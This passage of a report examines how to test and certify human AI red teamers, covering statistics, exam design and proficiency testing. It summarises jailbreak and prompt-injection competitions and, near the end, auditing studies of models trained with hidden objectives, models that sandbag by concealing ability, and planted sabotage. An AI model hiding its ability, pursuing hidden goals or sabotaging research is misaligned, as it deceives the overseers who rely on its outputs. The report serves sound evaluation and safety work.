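Ten tasks are also too few. The standard error of a skill estimate is roughly 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of tasks and p is the tester's chance of solving each one. For Ana that is 0.69, so a 95% range runs from about −0.5 to 2.2 and barely includes Ben's estimate. Forty similar tasks would halve the error. Tasks near a candidate's level are the most informative, and one that a candidate has a 5% chance of solving gives about a fifth as much information as one with a 50% chance. If a candidate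 solves everything, the estimate has no upper limit, so the 72 players with perfect scores in the 11-challenge contest could be equally good or differ widely in skill.

Measuring a task's difficulty requires many people to attempt it. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), a study of school questions, dropped any question with fewer than 200 responses. Only 13 of Crucible's 30 challenges would meet that minimum. In a young domain such as video, an examiner might find 30 candidates, and the error in each task's estimated difficulty would then be more than twice as large as with 200.

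AI agents are easier to recruit than human red teamers. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted the Rasch model to 11 agents that each attempted 250 security tasks four times. On a task of median difficulty, the model predicts that the top group of agents succeeds 77% of the time, the middle group 61% and the lowest group 42%. It also places the difficulty of 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability, with an uncertainty range of 48 to 78 tasks. Because every agent attempted every task, the model ranks the agents in the same order as their pass rates. However, it also puts agents and tasks on a common scale, so an examiner can see whether a test lacks easy or hard tasks.

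Gray Swan may be in the best position to build such a scale for human red teamers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's agent competition between late 2025 and August 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a new version with $300,000 in prizes. People who enter several rounds would supply the overlap the model needs. The organisers would have to record the tasks each person tried and gave up on, as well as the successes.

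### Where the model breaks

The Rasch model assumes that one number describes a tester's skill, so tasks should have the same order of difficulty for every tester. This often won't hold for red teamers. A biologist may find a laboratory question easy and an agent's file permissions hard, while a security engineer may find the opposite. Dziemian and colleagues found that the techniques that worked best against one kind of agent usually differed from those that worked best against another, so even a single security credential may need more than one scale.

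*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) tests whether the questions on a mathematics exam keep the same difficulty across groups of students. A red-teaming examiner could do the same by estimating task difficulties separately for biologists and engineers. If a task is much harder for one group after allowing for overall skill, it belongs on a separate scale.

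The model also assumes that skill stays fixed during the test. In Anthropic's public demonstration, nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. They had presumably learned from their own failures or from one another. In Gray Swan's competitions, participants saw at once whether an attack had worked, which helps in finding flaws but makes it harder to measure people's skill. A short exam with no feedback until the end would fit the assumption better but would be less like the job.

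Successes also aren't independent. The largest attack family that Dziemian and colleagues found worked in 21 of 41 scenarios. Once its inventor had discovered it, each further success with it added very little evidence of skill. The Rasch model would treat all 21 successes as independent evidence and give a high estimate of skill with too narrow an uncertainty range. Examiners could avoid this by counting one success per technique, or by choosing a set of tasks that no single technique can solve.

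Teams pose a different problem because an examiner can estimate a pair's skill but can't divide that estimate between its members. For example, the entrant who cleared the Anthropic demonstration with one universal technique was two people working together. If Ana solves a task 24% of the time and Ben 54%, at least one of them would succeed 65% of the time when they work separately. Working together, they might do much better by sharing ideas, or worse if one of them takes over. This is another reason to qualify whole teams, as the military does.

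Caution can also make people look less skilled than they are. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) explains that questions about whether two photographs show the same person can appear harder for trained examiners than for students because the two groups use the answer scale differently. A red teamer who submits only clear violations might similarly score below one who also submits every doubtful case and lets the judge decide.

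### What else to score

A client needs a tester who finds distinct flaws, grades them correctly, describes them so that engineers can reproduce them, and files few false reports.

A tester's range matters because repeated success with one technique leaves most of the product untested. Gray Swan removed exact duplicates from its data, but not near-copies. A better measure would be the number of distinct weaknesses, with a reviewer grouping near-copies, or the share of assigned scenarios in which the tester found any weakness. In 2025 Gray Swan also paid prizes for being first to break a target. This rewards novelty but favours people who are free in the opening hours.

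Severity ratings are harder to mark because raters disagree, as they did in *STAR*. When Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers to rate attacks' success on a five-point scale, agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49. An examiner who marks a candidate against a single expert's opinion may be measuring whether the two think alike. A panel should rate the examples first, and the examination should use only those the panel agrees on.

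Red teamers also need a separate score in each domain for how well they judge severity, because a sense of how serious a harm is does not carry over from one domain to another. Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator who can check code may still accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

A reproducible report states how often the attack works. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed. If an attack works half the time, an engineer who tries it once has a 50% chance of dismissing a real flaw, but one who tries it five times has about a 3% chance. An examiner could rerun each submission a fixed number of times and compare the result with the rate the candidate stated.

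False alarms waste the client's time. If one tester submits 10 reports of which 9 are real, and another submits 30 of which 12 are real, the second has found more flaws but has sent the client's engineers after 18 that do not exist. Which tester is better depends on whether a missed flaw or a wasted day does more harm, so a record should show both numbers. Examiners also have to be careful about what they call false. Sharma and colleagues received one report that looked like a universal success against the filters but was caused by a fault in how Anthropic had deployed them. Under a narrow marking scheme that report would earn nothing, although the fault was real and the company needed to know about it. Tests with planted flaws make this marking easier because the examiner knows what is there to find.

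### People and their tools

Many red teamers now write or buy software that generates attacks. In Mulla and colleagues' data from Crucible, users who relied at least partly on automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who worked by hand. Only 347 of the roughly 6,600 user-challenge pairs involved automation. The success rate was 76.9% in the 160 pairs where the user relied on automation alone and 63.1% in the 187 where the user also worked by hand.

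Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the gap doesn't show how much a tool would help a given person. People able to write attack software may be better testers anyway, and they may automate only when they mean to persist. Effort also differed, with automated sessions averaging 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. The sorting method probably widened that difference, because the researchers labelled any session with over 1,000 requests as automated and admit misclassifying some manual work. Still, manual solvers took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6, which fits the researchers' view that people do well on challenges that need one clever idea and software does well on those that need a long search.

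AI models can also do the attacking. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models. More capable models attacked better, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If the same holds for people, rising model capability is another reason credentials go out of date. But Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically uncertain link between a model's capability and its resistance to human attackers, who may still have been ahead of the models in the ways that matter for deception.

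By July 2026 automated attackers were beating people on at least one test. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models and tried it on a copy of Gray Swan's arena, using scenarios outside its training. It succeeded in 84% of them, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the human figure at 13%. Neither account gives the number of tries on each side, which can strongly affect success rates. Outside testers can't use GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it internal.

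Human expertise still adds a lot to weaker tools. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test in which the research group FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The random search found 63 universal attacks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert-guided search found 385 and 231 with half as many attacks. Neither search found any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so an examination using these tools against those two models would have given every candidate zero.

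*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) covers ordinary security challenges. On the hardest of the three it analyses, one team working with AI got much further than any AI working alone. Another team, which gave its AI only the text of the challenge, did no better than the autonomous agents. Each result comes from a single team, but they suggest that people help mainly by passing on what they know to the AI.

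A credential can measure a tester's skill with or without tools. Testing without tools is cheaper and fairer, since candidates can't raise their scores by buying better ones. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support the development of testers' skill, and without unaided tests, certifiers could not tell whether that skill was declining. But clients hire testers who will use tools, and banning them from the exam would reward candidates for practising something the job no longer requires.

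Most of the marks should probably come from work with tools, under two conditions. The examiner should give everyone the same tools and cap the number of attempts, because otherwise the examination partly measures computing budgets. The examiner should also run the tools without a person and score the results on the same scale as the candidates' work. *AIRTBench* (2025) shows that this is practical, since it scores AI agents on 70 challenges from Crucible, the site where people practise.

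Suppose the tool alone has a skill of 1.0 and a candidate using it reaches 1.5. On a task of difficulty 1, the candidate raises the chance of success from 50% to 62%. If another candidate scores 1.0 with the tool, the client could buy the tool and save the fee, unless that person is better at deciding what to test or at judging the tool's output. A shorter part of the assessment, without tools, could test those abilities. The certificate should state the tools and the attempt limit among its conditions.

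## Setting an entrance examination

An estimate of skill becomes a credential only when an examiner sets a cutoff score and passes the people above it. Several companies already sell exams that work this way, and a designer can study them before writing a new one.

### What is on sale

About a dozen certificates in AI red teaming were on the market in December 2026. Typically, a candidate attacks a staged target for a day or more and then writes a report. Learn Prompting, which runs the HackAPrompt competition, advertises a 24-hour exam on language models (*AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)*). Candidates for OffSec's *AI-300* certificate break into a simulated company network that contains AI systems. The hacking practice site Hack The Box launched a seven-day exam (*Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE*, 2026), which candidates can pass only if they write a "commercial-grade"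 report (*Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*). The training company 8kSec allows 24 hours for the attack and 24 for the report.

Some exams are cheaper or shorter. TCM Security's *Practical AI Pentest Associate* and TryHackMe's *AI1 Exam Guide* both describe unproctored exams. According to a candidate's review on the blog m8sec, The SecOps Group's exam gives people four hours to extract a secret key from each of eight models and requires no report.

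Two long-standing certifiers, EC-Council and GIAC, have only just entered the field. EC-Council is inviting applications for a beta exam for its *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)*, and a page of the same name from the reseller Fast Lane lists the online course at $2,199. GIAC is taking advance orders for its GAIPT certificate, but only from people who also buy an affiliated course.

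| Certificate | Format | Price | Domain | What a pass requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRTP+ (Learn Prompting) | Practical, 24 hours | $299, or $1,199 with the course | Language models | No pass mark published |
| OSAI+ (OffSec) | Practical, 24 hours plus 24 for the report, proctored | From $1,749 with the course | Language models, agents, retrieval systems, infrastructure | 75 of 100 points, with a full report |
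| COAE (Hack The Box) | Practical, 7 days | Comes with an annual subscription | Language models, classifiers, AI infrastructure | A commercial-grade report |
| PAPA (TCM Security) | Practical, 2 days plus 2 for the report | $249 with the course | One AI agent application | A successful attack and a report |
| AI1 (TryHackMe) | 13 scenarios within 48 hours | – | Chatbots, retrieval systems, model files | 70% |
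| COASP (EC-Council) | 70 questions, 6 hours | $100 application fee, plus voucher or course | Language models, agents, data pipelines | 60% to 85%, depending on the version |
| C-AI/MLPen (The SecOps Group, as m8sec describes it) | 8 models, 4 hours | £250 before discounts | Language models | 60%, no report |
| GAIPT (GIAC) | Practical, proctored | General sale from 9 February 2027 | Language models, retrieval systems, agents | No pass mark published |

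Other certificates come at the end of a course. Black Hat MEA's *Certified AI Penetration Tester* was a two-day online class in November 2026 that cost $1,400. The training company Tonex lists its own course in a US government catalogue, which does not endorse the courses in it. The entry, NICCS's *Certified AI Penetration Tester*, gives learning objectives but lists no prerequisites or pass requirement. An employer should treat certificates like these as proof of attendance unless the vendor can produce the exam.

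Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reports that ISC2, the non-profit behind the CISSP security certificate, hopes to start beta tests of an AI security credential in early 2027. The software testers' board ISTQB has added red teaming of generative AI to its syllabus for AI testers. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CREST's new AI scheme assesses companies that test AI systems. Its assessors look at the competence of a company's staff, but individuals cannot take it as an exam.

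### What the certificates leave out

None of these certificates covers the testing of image, voice or video generators, so a buyer of a video product has no certificate to ask for. Some training vendors teach attacks that use images or sound. Hack The Box's *AI Red Teamer*, the training path behind COAE, has a module on changing a few pixels so that a classifier mislabels an image. SANS's *SEC536*, the course affiliated with GAIPT, includes fooling computer vision systems and hiding instructions in images and audio, and Tonex has a module on deceiving image, text and audio models. All three teach students to attack models with images or sound, but not to judge what a generator produces.

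The certificates also treat AI red teaming almost entirely as a branch of computer security. Hack The Box touches on hate speech and misinformation in one module, mostly from the defender's side. No issuer examines candidates in biology, medicine or child safety.

None of the issuers in the table publishes a pass rate or a validity study for its certificate. In an older listing, Learn Prompting told buyers that its badge would place them in the "top 1%" of AI red-teaming experts, which nobody can check without knowing how many people pass. GIAC comes closest to publishing such evidence. It set the 67% pass mark for GOAA, a related certificate about attackers who use AI, with what it calls a psychometric standard-setting study. Morris, Spires and colleagues (2024), a working group of the US cybersecurity education programme NICE, noted that providers of short security courses also typically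 don't advertise whether anyone has validated the final exam.

### Building a practical exam

**The tasks should come from the job analysis.** Suppose an examination for testers of image-to-video generators has room for 16 tasks. The job analysis might justify four tasks on judging a picture and a prompt together, three on harm across a sequence of frames, three on real people's likenesses, two on sound, two on threat modelling and two on severity. Each task should name something the candidate does. All seven of GIAC's published objectives for GAIPT say that the candidate will "understand" a topic or "be familiar with" it, which would suit a written quiz as well as GIAC's hands-on exam. Morris and colleagues show that such wording can be tested in very different ways. For one line in the NICE list of security tasks, on identifying threat tactics, they point out that students could either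 write down common examples or investigate a simulated network with real tools and report on it.

The examiner should keep a private copy of the model, its filters and its settings, because a commercial developer may update a hosted model between one candidate's sitting and the next. This favours models with downloadable weights, which leaves out some of the strongest products. Candidates also need the same starting point. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten security professionals tested a university network of about 8,000 machines. The top finisher had studied the network from outside before receiving a test machine, and the researchers acknowledge that this helped.

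**Examiners should write the scoring rules before anyone sits the exam, because the rules can change how candidates rank.** Lin and colleagues gave each flaw points for technical difficulty and for severity, with severity points ranging from 1 for the least severe to 8 for a critical flaw. Participants who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it earned four-fifths of the points for the exploit's difficulty. Participants 1 and 4 each reported 13 valid flaws but scored 111.4 and 85.8. Participant 2 reported only eight and scored 90.0, ahead of participant 4. On severity alone, participant 4 would have come first with 64 points, and participant 1 would have had 44.

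An entrance exam can avoid much of this by marking each task as solved or not and setting separate tasks on severity, but the examiner still has to define "solved". OffSec wants a report that lets a competent reader replicate the attack by copying and pasting, and it cuts marks, sometimes to zero, when the documentation falls short. That rule suits ordinary software, but with a generative model the examiner also has to check the candidate's stated success rate. If the stated rate is one half, the examiner could rerun the attack 20 times and accept anything from 5 to 15 successes. If the stated rate is accurate, the result would fall outside that range only about 1% of the time.

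**Choosing the judges.** Morris and colleagues ask whether another expert would have scored the same work differently. An examiner can find out during the pilot by having two people mark every report without seeing each other's marks. A third person settles disagreements, and the examiner rewrites or drops any task that causes many of them. TryHackMe uses AI to help grade written answers, which saves money. But Wan and colleagues found that automated judges can judge identical outputs very differently, so a person should mark every candidate who lands near the pass mark.

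**Set the pass mark.** Many exams have a round number, such as 60%, 70% or 75%. A round number takes no account of how hard the tasks are. The usual remedy is the Angoff method, which takes its name from the American test specialist William Angoff. In the modified version that most examiners use, a panel goes through five steps:

1. The experts agree on a written description of a barely competent candidate, for example someone who can just about test a video generator without supervision.
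2. Each expert estimates, alone, the chance that such a candidate would solve each task.
3. The panel compares estimates and discusses the tasks on which they differ most, with pilot results to hand.
4. Each expert estimates again.
5. The examiner adds up each expert's estimates and averages the totals.

Suppose the experts on average give the barely competent candidate an 85% chance on four of the 16 tasks, 65% on six, 45% on four and 30% on two. The expected score is 3.4 + 3.9 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 9.7, so the pass mark is 10.

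The pass mark is the barely competent candidate's expected score, so that candidate passes only about half the time. The mark also depends on who is on the panel. If five experts' totals were 8.1, 9.2, 9.7, 10.1 and 11.4, the standard error of their average would be about 0.5, and another panel could easily have set the mark at 9 or 11.

EC-Council describes a similar method, in which it rates the difficulty of each question and combines the ratings into a separate pass mark for each version of the exam. This is why its pass marks range from 60% to 85%. Such a range can be fairer than a fixed mark if the ratings are sound.

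**Pilot the exam and check its reliability.** GIAC ran a beta of its GOAA exam and, according to GIAC, gave people who passed the beta the real certificate and people who failed a free attempt later. This is a good way to recruit pilot candidates. Their results go into a standard formula, the Kuder–Richardson formula 20:

reliability = n / (n − 1) × (1 − S / V)

n is the number of tasks, and V is the variance of the candidates' total scores. S is the sum, over all tasks, of the share of candidates who solved the task times the share who didn't. A reliability of 1 means the tasks rank the candidates consistently, and 0 means the scores are noise. If 16 tasks give S = 3.4 and V = 9, reliability is 16/15 × (1 − 3.4/9) = 0.66. Examiners usually want at least 0.8 when a job depends on the result. Adding similar tasks to triple the number should raise reliability to (3 × 0.66) / (1 + 2 × 0.66),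 or about 0.85.

### How long the exam has to be

The effect of exam length is easier to see in the number of wrong decisions. Suppose a client wants to reject a tester who solves half of the tasks of this kind and hire one who solves three quarters. Both sit the 16-task exam with a pass mark of 10, and success on one task doesn't affect the chance of success on another.

| Exam | Solves half the tasks, but passes | Solves three quarters, but fails |
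|---|---|---|
| 16 tasks, pass mark 9 | 40% | 3% |
| 16 tasks, pass mark 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 16 tasks, pass mark 11 | 11% | 19% |
| 48 tasks, pass mark 30 | about 6% | 1 to 2% |

If the panel moves the passing score by one point, the error rates change a great deal, but mostly by trading unqualified candidates who pass for qualified candidates who fail, or the reverse. Only adding tasks to the examination reduces both kinds of error.

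Retakes give weak candidates a better chance of passing, especially on short exams. Learn Prompting's course bundle includes two attempts, and TCM Security includes a free retake. A candidate who solves half the tasks on average has a 23% chance of passing the 16-task exam in one sitting, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of two. On the 48-task exam, the chance over two sittings is only about 11%. An issuer that allows retakes should set new tasks each time and print the number of attempts on the certificate.

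Tasks that aren't independent cause a similar problem. If the 16 tasks fall into four groups of four, and one idea solves every task in a group, the exam effectively has four tasks. The weaker tester then passes 31% of the time and the stronger one fails 26% of the time. OffSec's exam has eight scored targets, but six of them lie along two chains, and candidates enter each chain through a single machine. Based on OffSec's point values, a candidate who never gets into one of the chains can probably earn at most 65 points, so one early failure can decide the result. Real break-ins work this way, and an employer may like the realism, but the score is a weaker measure of a candidate's range than the number of targets suggests.

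The longer exam costs much more. If each task takes half an hour, 16 tasks fill a working day and 48 fill three. If two markers each spend 15 minutes on every task and earn $60 an hour, the rate that Lin and colleagues give for professional penetration testers, marking costs $480 per candidate for the short exam and $1,440 for the long one. Both exceed the $299 that Learn Prompting charges for an attempt. The longer exam also costs more to pilot. Lin and colleagues paid each participant $2,000 for at least ten hours, or at most $200 an hour. At $200 an hour, 30 pilot candidates would cost $48,000 for the short exam and $144,000 for the long one.

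A two-stage design gives everyone 16 tasks first. Candidates who solve 12 or more pass, and those who solve 8 or fewer fail. Those who solve 9, 10 or 11 take the other 32 tasks and need 30 out of 48 in total to pass. The weaker tester passes about 7% of the time and the stronger one fails about 4% of the time, while each completes about 28 tasks on average. This design keeps most of the long exam's accuracy with a little over half the work. The issuer still has to write and pilot all 48 tasks, so the savings are in marking and candidates' time.

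### Do certificates predict performance?

A reliable exam could still measure the wrong thing. Finding out would require comparing candidates' exam results with their later work. Nobody appears to have done this for AI red teaming, and there has hardly been time, because Hack The Box launched its exam in April 2026 and OffSec says candidates first sat its exam in July.

Conventional security has had certificates for decades, but the evidence for them is not much better. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 1,533 certificate holders in six countries, and a significant proportion reported better technical knowledge and job performance. Respondents judged themselves, the survey left out people without a certificate, and ISC2 sells certificates. *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens* (2026) collected software testers' opinions for and against their profession's certificates and had four experts rate how precise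 the favourable ones were. Claims about recognition and credibility scored 3.75 out of 5. The score reflects the experts' opinion of how well practitioners had described the benefits, and nobody examined the testers' work.

The study by Lin and colleagues is the best available because it measured work on a live network. The ten professionals found between 3 and 13 valid flaws each, and their total scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4. Participants who listed the same certificate finished far apart. That suggests a certificate leaves much of the difference between testers unexplained, though the study didn't test whether certificates predicted scores, and ten people would have been too few to settle it. With ten people, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Detecting a more plausible correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 people. People who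 failed the exam would also need to do the work, since a study of passers alone can't show how those who failed would have performed.

Employers who prefer certified testers are making a reasonable guess that certification indicates skill. Axios reports that employers often use ISC2's certificates as a proxy for knowledge and experience. A practical exam that resembles the job is probably a better proxy than a multiple-choice test. The issuer of a new certificate could check how well its exam predicts later performance by asking its first hundred candidates to test a second product six months later.

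### How an exam goes wrong

Leaked tasks are the most familiar problem. OffSec forbids candidates to discuss its exam, and GIAC threatened disciplinary action over any disclosure from its beta. Bans slow leaks but don't stop them, so the examiner has to watch the results. An old task may have leaked if it gets easier while new tasks do not. If 40 of the first 100 candidates solve a task and 70 of the next 100 do, the rise is more than four times its standard error. The examiner should retire the task and draw the tasks for each sitting from a larger bank. Sittings will then differ in difficulty, but the Rasch model can correct for this if they share some tasks.

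An unproctored exam also makes it easy for candidates to hand the work to an AI. In the university test, an AI system called ARTEMIS placed second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals, and one version of it cost about $18 an hour to run. AI agents have improved a great deal since then. A ban on AI would be hard to enforce at home. OffSec instead allows AI and warns that candidates who choose not to use it will probably find the exam extremely challenging.

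If candidates may use AI, the pass mark has to be well above what the AI achieves alone. Suppose an AI solves 9 of the 16 tasks on average. With a pass mark of 10, it would pass about 40% of the time, and so would a candidate who did nothing but run it. The issuer should test the best available tools before each sitting and reset the mark or replace tasks when the tools' scores get too close to it. Candidates who can't explain their own reports, or whose results closely match the tool's, may be relying on it entirely. A 20-minute interview would expose many of them. The examiner asks the candidate to reproduce two findings, then changes something about the target and asks what the candidate would try next.

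Coaching is harder to separate from honest preparation. *Certified AI/ML Pentester*, 1337's review of The SecOps Group's exam, reports that the mock exam made clear what the examiners expected and points readers to video walkthroughs of it. Such practice may teach useful skills, but when every task follows one pattern, such as extracting a secret, candidates can rehearse the pattern. The sign of this is that a group does very well on familiar kinds of task and badly on a new one. The examiner should therefore include a few unfamiliar targets in every sitting and compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar targets. The examiner can publish the list of skills as long as the targets change.

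Most of the issuers also sell the training. Hack The Box's *Academy Certifications* requires candidates to finish the company's entire course before taking an exam. EC-Council requires either two years' experience in information security or attendance at its official training. Such an issuer gains when its students pass, because a high pass rate attracts more students, and can also gain when they fail and buy another attempt. Neither incentive proves that any issuer has distorted its results. Signs of distortion would be a pass mark that falls without a new panel, or students of the issuer's course who pass much more often than outsiders but do no better on unfamiliar targets.

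The remedy is to separate the course from the exam. People who teach or sell the course should not write the tasks, mark the reports or sit on the Angoff panel. Anyone should be able to buy the exam without the course, as Learn Prompting already allows, and the issuer should publish separate pass rates for its own students and for everyone else.

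## Reassessing testers over time

A tester who passed an exam two years ago may be a poor choice today. They may have lost skill through lack of practice, developers may have fixed the weaknesses the tester knew how to exploit, or companies may be selling a kind of model that did not exist at the time of the exam.

Each problem needs its own remedy. Someone who is out of practice needs to practise and then take a test much like the old one. A tester whose attacks have stopped working may be just as skilled as before and mainly needs time with current targets. Repeating the old exam would not reveal this problem, because the old attacks still work there. Testing a new kind of model requires a new job analysis and a new endorsement, even for someone who recently passed the old exam.

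An examiner can tell lost skill from outdated attacks by testing a tester on both a frozen copy of an old target and a current one. A tester who does worse than before on the frozen copy has probably lost skill. If the tester does as well as before on the frozen copy but badly on the current target, while other testers cope with it, outdated attacks are the more likely cause.

Nobody appears to have measured how fast red-teaming skill fades. Other professions mostly assume that skills fade. Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, write that most practising internists will lose knowledge after training unless they keep learning, but they give no rate that a certifier could use to set a renewal date.

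### When to reassess

Most issuers set a fixed term for their credentials, and the terms vary widely. CREST (2022) set a single term for all its qualifications, and SISA, a security company that also certifies people, uses the same term in its *Recertification Policy*. ISTQB (2024) gives its expert software testers a much longer one. Natural Resources Canada certifies people who inspect materials for hidden flaws without damaging them, work that somewhat resembles red teaming.

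| Issuer | Credential | Lasts | How the holder renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn Prompting | AIRTP+ | 1 year | Continuing education modules |
| CREST | All qualifications (2022 terms) | 3 years | – |
| SISA | Its certificates | 3 years | – |
| OffSec | OSCP+, for conventional penetration testers | 3 years | A recertification exam, another qualifying exam, or education credits |
| OffSec | OSCP, from the same exam | For life | No renewal |
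| Natural Resources Canada | Non-destructive testing | Up to 5 years | Includes proof of continued satisfactory work |
| ISTQB | Expert Level | 7 years | A retake or credits, separately for each module |

A fixed period is easy to run because employers can check a date in seconds and testers know when to prepare. But the date doesn't reflect what has happened since the exam. SISA at least requires its certification staff to justify the period by considering, among other things, changes in regulations and standards. An AI scheme could also consider how quickly developers replace models, which would favor a period closer to one year than to seven.

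The method of renewal matters as much as the period. OffSec lets holders keep the OSCP+ by passing another of its exams, such as the one for web applications, so a tester can renew without repeating the work that the certificate covers. ISTQB is stricter, because extending one module's certificate does not extend another's. That rule would suit the separate endorsements for type of model, subject and part of the system. However, ISTQB lets holders submit the same activity for credit towards two certificates, which would be risky where the certificates cover different domains.

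A certifier can rely on a record of recent work instead of a date. The US programme that accredits laboratories for Common Criteria evaluations, described on NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* page, requires each laboratory to complete a commercial evaluation successfully every year. Such a record is easy to check, comes from real jobs and shows who has stopped practising. But it is weak evidence that testers are still good, because a red teamer who misses every flaw still delivers a finished report, which may please the client. The record is more useful if a second team has tested some of the same products.

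The third option is to reassess testers after a major change, such as the arrival of a new type of model or a much stronger defence. This limits reassessment to when it is needed, but someone has to decide which of the many model releases count, and an issuer that sells exams has a reason to count too many. A certifier could decide by running a small trial in which ten certified testers examine the new target, which contains planted flaws of the same kinds and in the same numbers as the old one. If they found 20 flaws on average in the old target and find 11 in the new one, the certificate no longer describes what its holders can do, and the certifier should offer an update.

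### How laboratories check each other

Laboratories that analyse food, water or blood have to show customers year after year that their results are right, and they do this partly through proficiency testing. An organiser sends each laboratory a portion of the same batch of material and compares the results. The final draft of ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for these organisers, sets out the basic steps (ISO/IEC, 2023). The organiser checks that the portions are alike and will not change in transit, decides on a reference value, turns each laboratory's result into a score, and judges it. A companion standard, ISO 13528, covers the statistics, and its methods apply to individuals as well as laboratories (ISO, 2022).

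The most familiar score is the z-score:

z = (participant's result − reference value) / standard deviation

Suppose an organiser plants 30 flaws in a private copy of a model, and testers find 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A tester who finds 12 scores (12 − 20) / 3 = −2.7. ISO/IEC treat scores between −2 and 2 as acceptable. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more in either direction is unacceptable and requires action. This tester gets a warning, but finding one flaw fewer would have made the score −3. A laboratory's measurement can be wrong by being too high or too low, but a red teamer who finds 28 flaws has done well, so only low scores should count against testers. The organiser might still check whether unusually high scores came from leaked answers.

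If all testers were equally good and their scores followed a bell curve, about 2% would still fall below −2 in each round and get a warning by luck alone. One warning should therefore lead to a second test. Only about one tester in 2,000 would get two warnings in a row by luck, so two in a row are a much better reason to suspend a credential.

The example has a weakness, because both the average and the standard deviation come from the testers. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, warned in a 2006 protocol that a standard deviation taken from the participants gives about 95% of them an acceptable score, whatever their quality. It recommends a figure based on what customers need. A red-teaming scheme could set the reference value in the same way. If clients need testers who find 26 of the 30 flaws, give or take 3, the average tester scores −2.0, at the threshold for a warning, and the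 tester who found 12 scores −4.7. If the whole profession were falling short, scores based on the group would not show it.

Small groups make the average unreliable too, and IUPAC warns against relying on it with fewer than about 15 participants. With nine testers and a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of the average is 1. ISO/IEC recommend at most 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.9 here. They allow an adjusted score that adds this uncertainty to the denominator, (12 − 20) / √(3² + 1²) = −2.5. IUPAC advises against the adjustment because it hides the poor reference value, and would instead label the ordinary score "provisional". The label seems better for a credential because an employer can see it.

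In a new field there may be only two or three people to compare. For such cases, ISO/IEC describes splitting one sample between two laboratories, with the better-equipped one serving as the reference. Similarly, two video testers could examine the same generator in the same week and compare their findings. This wouldn't rank them reliably, but it would show each tester what they had missed.

ISO/IEC also describe blind tests, in which the sample looks like an ordinary customer's. These matter for red teaming because people probably try harder when they know an examiner is watching. A certifier could ask a cooperating company to commission a normal test of a product with planted flaws. The certifier would have to pay for the whole job, so it could do this only occasionally.

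ISO/IEC rule out z-scores for severity grades, because the step from grade 1 to grade 2 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5. An organiser can instead take a grade that, say, 80% of participants agree on as the reference, and accept answers within one grade of it. ISO/IEC also discourage averaging scores over several samples, because a good average can hide a serious failure on one of them.

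### Experiments with planted flaws

Proficiency testing of red teamers requires models with known flaws. AI researchers have begun to build such models, mostly to compare methods of investigation rather than to grade people. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams with different access looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams differed in both members and access, so four results cannot show how much each contributed.

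The organisers also cannot run the game again with the same people, who now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* lists this among its reasons for using AI agents, along with variation in human auditors' skill and the difficulty of recruiting enough experts. An agent can start from the same state any number of times. Anthropic's agent solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and in 42% when a further process pooled the findings of many agents. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used the game while developing it.

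In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners gave one team of three or four people five models. Two concealed some of their ability in tests, and the other three were harmless but had distracting quirks. After 160 person-hours the team had classified one model correctly and had wrongly judged all three harmless models to be concealing ability. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

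The team got extra time along with the extra access, so both may have contributed to the improvement. It used the new access to find the model it had missed, which suggests that access mattered. The same kind of team had made only one mistake on five easier models in a 40-hour trial, so much of the poor result was due to harder targets. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models are too few to estimate detection rates. Their harmless decoys are still worth copying, because a tester who flags everything would go unnoticed on a target that contains only real flaws.

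*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a study with more people, had similarly modest results. Its 25 auditors made 104 audits and fully identified planted flaws 17% of the times they encountered them. Combining several people's audits found more flaws. A certifier that expects individuals to find nearly everything in a hard target would fail almost everyone, so it probably makes sense to reassess teams as well.

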